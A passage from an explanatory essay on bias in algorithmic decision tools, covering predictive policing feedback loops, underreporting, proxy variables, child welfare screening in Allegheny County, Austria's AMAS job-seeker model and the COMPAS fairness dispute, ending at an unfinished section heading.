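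That long run can be extremely long, though. The number of red balls in this urn grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11. Starting from 100 of each, the force would have to record trillions of crimes before B got 90 per cent of the visits. The loop works faster when the crime rates are further apart. It also works faster when the system discards old data, because each new crime then makes up more of the record. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round, using estimated rates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending the officer only to the area with more estimated drug use, which should have had 56.7 per cent of the visits.

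Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports count for half of the data and match true crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier part of Oakland about 60 per cent of the visits, which is only about three percentage points too high. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how much of the data comes from the police's own discoveries and how well residents' reports reflect crime.

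Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction, which is to discard some of the officer's discoveries. If the officer goes to A 90 per cent of the time, the force ignores 90 per cent of the crimes the officer finds in A and 10 per cent of those in B. Let p be the share of visits to A. The chance of adding a red ball is then

p × λ_A × (1 − p),

and the chance of adding a black ball is

(1 − p) × λ_B × p.

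The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so the new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. The welfare office could get the same result without throwing data away by dividing the number of frauds it found by the chance of a check. That gives 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 in North and 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 in South, which are the true numbers.

In simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right split, though PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy. The correction requires the police to know how likely they were to visit each place, and to visit every place sometimes. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go and that residents' reports track true crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is uneven and that their solutions might not work without this assumption.

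### Drug arrests in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Police records alone cannot show how much crime the police miss, so Lum and Isaac combined a 2011 national survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

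Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. This gap came directly from the police records, without a feedback loop. To test for a loop, they assumed that extra patrols would lead police to record 20 per cent more crime in the targeted places, and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for those places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

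PredPol replied that it doesn't use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its predictions. The developer of HunchLab, a rival product, likewise said that its models focus on property and violent crime and use reports from victims. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data had included reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare it with health surveys. Some critics also objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, often in a private home, and that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession.

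Lum is right that any algorithm of this type would reproduce a bias in its data. But drug use is close to a worst case, because there is usually no victim to call the police and the records depend mostly on where officers look. We therefore can't use the Oakland figures to estimate how large the bias would be for burglary or robbery.

### Crimes that victims don't report

Relying on victims' reports removes crimes that police discovered themselves from the data, but victims don't report crime equally often everywhere. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines this difference using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of people who had been victims of crime in the first half of that year ranged from 5 to 18 per cent, and the share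 of victims who told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match these figures, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each covering one square kilometre. In Usaquén, which had the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate, the model predicted 20.4 per cent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported crimes, it predicted 126.1 per cent. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A simple moving average produced similar errors, so the errors came more from the data than from the choice of model.

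This bias can leave people with too little protection as well as too much policing, and it's hard to guess which groups it will affect. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings, although Black Americans have less reason to trust the police and might be expected to report less crime.

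Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. The number of hot spots in each district became roughly right, but the model often chose the wrong squares, because the division raises every square's prediction in a district by the same proportion, even where victims had reported nearly everything. Correcting each square would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that uses only crime records and flags areas whose reporting pattern differs from that of otherwise similar areas. This could help a city decide where to run a survey, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

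### Do the loops happen in practice?

The Oakland and urn simulations assume that patrols discover crime. Developers of the software reply that patrols are meant to prevent it, and some evidence supports this. Akpinar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots, while about 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. If patrols mainly deter crime, the loop reverses. A targeted square records less crime, its score falls, and the patrols move elsewhere.

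Jabri tested this in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019, the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in its daytime forecasts, which changed the squares that officers saw. The software kept calculating squares from the old list of crimes in the background, so Jabri could compare the squares officers received before the change with those they would have received after it under the old list. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 targeted squares. Jabri also found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, which makes sense because officers have a lot of discretion over whom to stop.

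So the direction of the loop seems to depend on which crimes go into the forecast. A system that uses robberies may partly correct itself, while one that uses traffic offences or drug possession may reinforce its own predictions. Patrols can still be unfair when the loop is weak. Jabri found that they widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and for traffic incidents. For violent crime, the gap grew because arrests of white people fell.

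The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods PredPol targeted and those it did not, across more than 5.9 million predictions for dozens of US law enforcement agencies. This is good evidence that the burden of the patrols was unequal, but it can't establish a feedback loop, because differences in crime or in reporting could produce the same pattern. The company's defence, quoted by The Markup (2021), was that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other predictive models. This is unconvincing, because Lum and Isaac's run of the algorithm didn't use race either.

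*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent 0.36 per cent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. A disparity remained after the researchers accounted for population density, socioeconomic status and the demand for policing that crime creates. This supports the idea that police have more opportunities to record crime in some neighbourhoods than in others, whether or not they use predictive software.

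*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of policing with PredPol's algorithm and with ordinary hot-spot maps, which direct officers to places with a lot of past crime. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol was generally more accurate and treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become the less fair of the two in a longer simulation. In some cases, the loops sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. The simulation assumed that extra officers detect more crime but don't deter any, so it probably overstates the loop for the kinds of crime that Jabri found patrols reduced. The results still suggest that going back to simpler maps would not solve the problem.

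Several cities have stopped using predictive policing. The Los Angeles Police Department ended its use of PredPol in spring 2020. Its inspector general had found too little data to show that the software reduced crime, according to R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted to ban it in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

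### Checking people at random

An institution can break the feedback loop by choosing some of its checks at random. In Ensign and colleagues' model, if the force sent the officer to a random neighbourhood each day, the records would converge on the true crime rates, because past records would no longer affect where the officer looked. A welfare office's random checks would also cover people the model did not flag, so the office could estimate the model's false positive rate. Elzayn and colleagues could simulate different audit policies only because the IRS audits some taxpayers at random.

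Suppose the welfare office can make 1,000 checks a year. It finds fraud in 30 per cent of the checks its model recommends, but would find it in only 10 per cent of random ones. If it makes 100 of the checks at random, it can expect to find 280 frauds instead of 300. That seems a small loss in return for learning whether the model works. But the office would also investigate more honest people, because 90 in every 100 random checks would fall on them, compared with 70 in every 100 targeted checks.

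A hundred checks are also too few to estimate fraud rates precisely. With 50 in each district, a true fraud rate of 10 per cent could easily look like 4 or 16 per cent. To measure it to within about 2 percentage points, the office would need roughly 860 checks in each district. It could reach that number by combining results over several years, as long as the fraud rate doesn't change much over that time.

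The office could also give most people a small, known chance of a check and people with high scores a larger one. It would then weight each fraud it finds by one divided by that person's chance of a check, as in the North and South calculation. This wastes fewer checks but makes the estimates less stable, because one fraud found among people with a 1 per cent chance of a check counts as 100.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that costs and ethics often rule out randomised trials in high-stakes public services such as criminal justice and child abuse prevention. A child protection hotline could not ignore a random sample of the calls that suggest a child is in danger, but it could investigate some of the calls it would normally close, chosen at random, although each investigation would intrude on a family.

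Random checks also don't correct label bias, because investigators who record one group's honest mistakes as fraud will probably still do so when cases are picked at random.

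## Why does removing race, gender or nationality not remove the bias?

The hospital algorithm, the IRS's audit selection and PredPol all worked without data on race, and all three still produced racial gaps. Let Y be the label, X the features left in the model, and a a person's group. A model that predicts Y from X as well as possible gives the score

E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, a] × P(a | X).

If the office deletes the group column, the model can no longer use a person's actual group. But the score is still a weighted average over the groups. Each group contributes the average label among its members who share the person's other features, weighted by the chance that somebody with those features belongs to that group.

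Suppose 10 per cent of the welfare office's claimants in both group A and group B commit fraud, but investigators record more of group B's honest mistakes as fraud. The files then show fraud for 10 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The office deletes the group column and keeps only the district.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants in group A | 800 | 200 |
| Claimants in group B | 200 | 800 |
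| True fraud rate | 10% | 10% |
| Score | 12% | 18% |

West's score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 per cent, and East's is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 per cent. The average score is now 13.2 per cent in group A and 16.8 per cent in group B, so the deletion has cut the gap from 10 points to 3.6. But a threshold of 15 per cent would still flag everyone in East, which includes 80 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A. The deletion also moves some of the harm to the 200 members of group A who live in East, whose score rises from 10 per cent to 18.

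If the gap in the labels is the same size, d, for every value of X, the gap in average scores is

d × (average of P(B | X) in group B − average of P(B | X) in group A).

Here the gap is 10 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 3.6 points. It would be zero if the features were useless for predicting group, and the full 10 points if they predicted it perfectly. The gap can persist even if no single feature is a close proxy for group, because several weak proxies can together predict it well. If 98 per cent of the claimants in East who need an interpreter belong to group B, those claimants score 19.8 per cent, almost as if the office had kept the column. The variables on Dutch-language skills in Rotterdam's welfare fraud model could have the same effect.

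### When it helps to keep the characteristic

A model can also use the protected characteristic to correct for uneven police records, which is an argument for keeping it. Suppose the police record half of the offences that group A commits and all of those that group B commits. Two defendants each have four past arrests, but the one from group A has committed eight offences and the one from group B has committed four. Each will continue offending at their past rate. If the groups are the same size, a model given only the arrests predicts six offences for each defendant, which is too low for the one from group A and too high for the one from group B. A model also given their group can predict eight and four. In this example, removing the characteristic harms group B because the police record its offences more fully.

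However, the model can learn the correction only if the label counts future offences equally well in both groups. If the label is future arrests, both defendants will have about four more arrests, and nothing in the data will show that an arrest means something different in each group. If the label is biased against group B, as in the East and West example, putting the group column back restores the full 10-point gap. Including a protected characteristic can therefore help when the features are mismeasured and the label is sound, but it does damage when the label is biased. An institution whose features and labels come from the same staff will often have trouble telling which case applies.

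### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model without race as a feature, to help decide which families to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of child abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") and a supervisor decides. The tool gives each child in the household a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest one. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated predictive risk model to help decision-makers in child protection.

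The county wanted more consistent decisions. Screeners could already look up a family's history in a linked data warehouse, but they had little guidance on how to weigh it, and the county couldn't check whether they had read it. The tool condenses that history into a number. If the number is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must explicitly approve closing the case.

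The label is whether a court orders the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes this as the probability of "safety issues so significant" that a judge will order a removal. That description treats a removal as a measurement of danger, but a removal is also a decision by officials. If they remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, the label is biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Allegheny's officials may behave differently, but the tool's accuracy at predicting removals doesn't show whether they do.

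The features come from past child protection reports, courts, jails, other county systems and birth records. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the first version also used records of public assistance and public behavioural health services. Such records include a parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme but not one who pays a private clinic, so the data describe poorer families more fully than richer ones. The second version, from November 2018, dropped the public assistance data. But jail records and earlier reports also carry information about poverty, so the formula above suggests that some of the effect survived. Some of it may reflect real risk, since Rittenhouse and colleagues point to evidence that poverty itself increases maltreatment.

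### What the caseworkers did with the scores

The scores differ by race even though race is not an input. According to county documentation that Cheng and colleagues quote, 47 per cent of Black children and 39 per cent of white children had received a score of 15 or more by the end of 2017. Ten per cent of Black children had received a score below 10, compared with 29.6 per cent of white children.

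Cheng and colleagues compared the county's actual decisions with what would have happened if it had investigated everyone with a score of at least 15.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

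A cut-off of 15 produces almost the largest gap of any cut-off between 10 and 20, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off in that range. In interviews, workers told Cheng and colleagues that they judged each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. Supervisors overrode the default for 21 per cent of the children the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. However, Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of bail hearings in which judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in ways that widened the racial gap.

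The table also shows that Black families were not investigated less often as the gap narrowed. The screen-in rate rose for both groups, by 9.3 points for Black children and 11.6 for white children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, covering 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the county adopted the tool, that gap fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, the gap roughly halved from 6.4 points. Most of the change came from the highest scores, where the default is to investigate. The racial gap in removals within three months also fell by about 1.7 points, although this estimate barely meets a weak standard of statistical significance.

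A tool with a 20-point gap of its own could still reduce the gap in the county's decisions, probably because workers used to follow family history only loosely and investigated Black families more often than white families with the same history. A strict cut-off would turn every difference in scores into a difference in decisions. A default that applies only to the highest scores leaves most decisions to the workers, but makes it harder for them to treat two equally high-scoring families differently.

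This result calls for caution. The article discloses that two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. Its yearly figures show that the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then rebounded, though the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Its evidence that decisions became more accurate counts a closed case as a mistake if the child entered foster care within six months. This measure is so close to the tool's own label that it can't detect a bias in removals.

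Hospital records provide a measure of harm from outside the child protection system. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of workers could see the score for only some families. Among 4,681 children, access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and reduced a broader index of harm by 0.05 standard deviations. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at similarly low risk. With it, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and the apparent reductions in racial and other disparities in harm were not statistically significant.

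Workers in the trial did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, which the model did not use. If so, the benefit came from workers adding information the model lacked, and an agency that automated the decision would lose that benefit.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Sociological Science*, 2026), a smaller study, suggests that the scores have less influence. The researchers transcribed team discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams that could see a score welcomed it when it matched their own view, ignored it when it fell in the middle of the range (one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number") and explained it away when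 it contradicted it. They usually argued that the model gave too much weight to old history or lacked information about a recent divorce or relapse. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew that researchers were watching.

These workers had correctly identified a weakness of the features. They were less able to notice bias in the label, because a team discussion does not reveal whether past removals were fair. Human review is therefore a partial safeguard, and its effect will vary with the agency. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo describe another randomised evaluation, of 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. They found that access to a score increased foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk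 and reduced later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

Allegheny County has responded to critics such as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks mainly by saying that the tool supports its workers' judgement and never replaces it. Cheng and colleagues' findings support this claim. In its *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county also argues that the perceived effects of such tools differ from the actual ones. But the county's response concerns what happens after the score appears, and does not address whether removals are a fair label. Families are also poorly placed to raise that question, because they and their lawyers may not learn the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

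Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm, and California abandoned its plans for one, partly over concerns about race. Allegheny has kept its tool and revised it several times. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' July 2026 article, the latest version is the third, from 2019.

### Bias in case notes and other text

Gender is much harder to remove from a case note than from a table, where an office can simply delete the column. Models often handle text through embeddings, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar lists. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested how much of the bias in training labels models reproduce through embeddings. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated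 these scores as correct, then added bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They trained models to predict the biased scores from embeddings of the CVs, essays, transcripts and references, without a column for gender.

To measure the bias, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and words such as "daughter", and compared the predictions. They proved that, for an ideal model, this difference equals

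(difference with uncorrupted labels) + 2b × (P(male | male version) − P(male | female version)),

averaged over the applications. The second term has the same form as the gap in the East and West example, with the size of the label bias multiplied by how well the features reveal the group. In these embeddings, the difference between the two probabilities was 0.91, so almost all of the injected bias came back. With b at 2.5, a model choosing the top 20 per cent of applicants admitted practically no women.

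The usual remedy is to redact words that reveal these traits. When Isley and colleagues replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones, a model could still pick out the man from a random pair of one man and one woman 81 per cent of the time, down from over 99 per cent. The remaining clues were subtle patterns in the text that no list of banned words would cover.

Isley and colleagues had more success when they chose what information to keep. They worked with admissions staff to list 396 criteria the staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score every application on them. Models that used only these scores showed almost no bias in the rewriting test, and they admitted the best and most gender-balanced classes of any method tested. Gender was still slightly predictable from the criteria, at 62 per cent. This approach follows Zanger-Tishler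 and colleagues' advice to leave out features that matter little to the true outcome, but it can't correct bias in how assessors weigh the criteria. When Isley and colleagues simulated assessors who favoured economics, business and engineering degrees, which more men hold, the quality of the admitted class fell as the favouritism grew.

With the uncorrupted scores, the embedding model slightly favoured women (by 0.64 points), although the admissions officers apparently had not. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed relevant qualities that were more common among women, and that gender served as a proxy for them. They offer a similar explanation for Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". That algorithm could have behaved this way because it lacked relevant information about applicants, although most people blamed biased hiring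 records. A gendered pattern in a model's output therefore does not prove that the institution's past decisions were biased.

Language models can add a bias that didn't come from the agency. Social workers in England have begun to use them to summarise case notes, and a summary may influence how much care somebody gets. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, published in 2025, Sam Rickman took the records of 617 older people from a London council and made a male and a female version of each. He had several models summarise both versions, which produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. He found no differences by gender in the summaries from Meta's Llama 3. Google's Gemma included more about physical and mental health problems in its summaries of the male versions, and more often played down the person's needs in its summaries of the female versions. In one pair,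 the summaries described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations.

Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about particular products today. But each pair of records differed only in gender, and nobody had trained the models on the council's decisions, so the bias must have come from what the models had learned elsewhere, mostly from general text. A council could reduce this kind of bias by switching to another model, but that would not fix bias in its own records.

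If social workers had written less about women's pain than about men's, both versions of a woman's record would contain the same omission, and Rickman's test would miss it. To find that bias, the council would have to compare its notes with an independent assessment of the same people's needs.

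## What if the data are accurate and the society is unequal?

Suppose the council made that comparison and found that its notes described men's and women's needs equally well. A model trained on them could still score the two groups differently, because men and women live in different circumstances. Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, separates this case from errors in the data. She sorts biased data into three kinds using two questions, which Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, set out roughly like this:

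1. Do the data differ systematically from the reality they are meant to describe? If they don't, and that reality is unequal, the bias is societal.
2. If they do differ, is a structural inequality the direct cause? If it is, the bias is socio-technical. If not, it is technical.

Lopez's example of technical bias is a thermometer placed too close to a heater. Her examples of socio-technical bias include the American hospital algorithm that used spending as its label. Societal bias appears when employers turn women down more often than men and employment records accurately reflect this.

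Lopez uses "structural inequality" to mean inequality along traits that local discrimination law protects. This definition is precise but, as she acknowledges, leaves out poverty. An institution can in theory fix the first two kinds of bias with better data, another label or another model. But when the bias is societal, the data contain no error to fix, so Lopez argues that the institution has to change how it uses the scores.

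### Predicting who will find a job in Austria

Her main example is AMAS, a statistical model that Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, began developing in 2016 to estimate each job seeker's chances. Around 2015, according to Bachberger-Strolz in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, unemployment was rising faster than the budget for job programmes, and a debate began about how to target the money. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists the model's inputs as age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case.

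The service used records from 2015 onwards to predict whether a person would get at least three months of work within the next seven months (short term) and at least six months of work within two years (long term). It put people with a chance of at least 66 per cent in the high group, people below 25 per cent in the low group, and everyone else in the middle group.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a coefficient for each of a person's traits and converts the total into a probability. A negative coefficient lowers the predicted odds of finding work by a fixed proportion. According to Lopez, being a woman, having childcare duties, having a disability, having non-EU citizenship and being over 30 lowered a person's predicted chances, and being over 50 lowered them more.

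These deductions compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man with none of these traits has a 70 per cent chance, and that each trait multiplies his odds by 0.6.

| Traits with a deduction | Predicted chance | Group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | High |
| One | 58% | Middle |
| Two | 46% | Middle |
| Three | 34% | Middle |
| Four | 23% | Low |

The middle group was to get the most support, so in this example one deduction helps a person but four hurt them. Lopez's main objection is that the service would have concentrated on people with a few disadvantages and sent those with many elsewhere.

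Accounts differ on how much the low group would have lost. Fahimi and colleagues write that only the middle group received support. Lopez writes that the service planned to move the low group to outside agencies, which were supposed to improve their chances enough to qualify for the middle group. She cites an evaluation warning that the move might be a "one-way street". The trade publication PPC Land, reporting on a 2025 judgment, writes that the low group kept access to 90–95 per cent of the support measures but not to expensive specialist training. This milder account is probably closer to the formal rules, since it draws on court documents, but expensive training may still be what a person with poor chances needs most.

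Lopez calls the deduction for women a correct, if simplified, picture of the Austrian labour market. This seems mostly right. An official's judgement matters much less in determining whether somebody held a job for three months than whether they committed fraud. And if employers reject a woman for being a woman, her chances really are lower. Deleting the gender column would make the model overestimate her chances without changing how employers behave. That overestimate could keep her out of the middle group.

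The same model also had the other two kinds of bias. It allowed only two genders, although Austrian law recognises more. Lopez classes this limit as a socio-technical bias. The model also learned from pre-COVID-19 labour-market data, so its forecasts were out of date once the pandemic hit tourism and retail. This technical bias is likely to hurt people in insecure jobs most.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

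A bias is societal only if the model describes reality correctly, and an independent test found that the AMAS model often didn't. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) ran the model on data about young job seekers in Vienna and found that it would put more than 30 per cent of them in the wrong group. They considered this error rate too high for practical use.

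The model was also biased by gender. Achterhold and colleagues found that it tended to put women wrongly in the high group, which the service did not prioritise. These women would have lost help because the model overestimated their job prospects, despite the deduction for women that public criticism had concentrated on. Most of the correction methods the researchers tried made the model fairer without making it less accurate, so at least part of the bias was fixable. Young people in one city may differ from other job seekers, though, and the result for women over 50 could be quite different.

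Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) used German administrative data to predict long-term unemployment and found that models with good average accuracy could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups. In an unequal society, a model can therefore predict disadvantage accurately overall and still make more errors about disadvantaged people.

### The service's defence and the court cases

The service's head, Johannes Kopf, defended AMAS as a way to arrange support faster and get more people into work, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The service also stressed that its advisers would make the final decision. They had to interview each person first, and the software could not overwrite their corrections to the model's result. They were meant to consider things the model ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing.

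In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day the service had planned to make its use compulsory. The authority argued that no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling, and that advisers might simply adopt the scores, which would amount to the automated decision-making that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts.

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service, finding that the advisers had full authority over the decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

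By the time the service won, it had deleted all the data and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million, and Kopf said it would not revive AMAS. The courts dealt with data protection, so they did not decide whether a public body may give less help to people because employers discriminate against them.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about unequal base rates concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (later equivant) that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) that concluded the tool was biased against Black defendants.

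The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The following rates, for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, are based on counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
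| False positive rate (flagged, among those not rearrested) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, among those rearrested) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score. The tool was also far more likely to give a low score to white defendants who were arrested again than to Black defendants who were.

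In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the finding. Its main argument, based on the last row of the table, was that flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to be arrested again, so a judge could read a high score the same way for both. Other researchers showed that the scores were also calibrated. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) confirmed that both claims were approximately true and that ProPublica's error rates were correct.

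### Why both sides had their numbers right

Chouldechova explained the conflict with a formula that uses two more measures. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

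Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have the outcome, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN. These people make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each of them the model also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people without the outcome. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

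FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6, and each group has 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the model correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, so the false positive rate is 0.40. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, it correctly flags 180 of 300 and wrongly flags 120 of 700, so the rate is 0.17.

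The formula also shows where the gap in Florida came from. Black defendants' false positive rate was 1.91 times that of white defendants, which is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63. The tool caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders, which contributes 1.38. Its PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants, which contributes 0.85 and so narrows the gap.

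Chouldechova calculated that if the PPV for Black defendants stayed at the white level, the tool could lower their false positive rate to the white rate only by missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were arrested again, up from 28 per cent. The alternative, which she thought preferable in some cases, is to let the PPV differ between groups, for example by using a separate threshold for each. A score of 6 would then count as high risk for defendants of one race but not the other.

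*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that doesn't depend on a threshold. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, the average score among people without the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people with the outcome. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

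A little algebra shows why. If scores are calibrated as probabilities, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the model predicts perfectly and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can all nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to scores from human judges as well as software.

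So ProPublica's error rates don't by themselves show that COMPAS used race or that its data were wrong. Lopez classes the tool's uneven accuracy as socio-technical bias, but this seems premature, because accurate data can produce the same pattern when base rates differ between groups. The theorems don't prove Northpointe right either, because they show only that the company could not have satisfied every condition, not that it satisfied the right one.

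### Are the base rates real?

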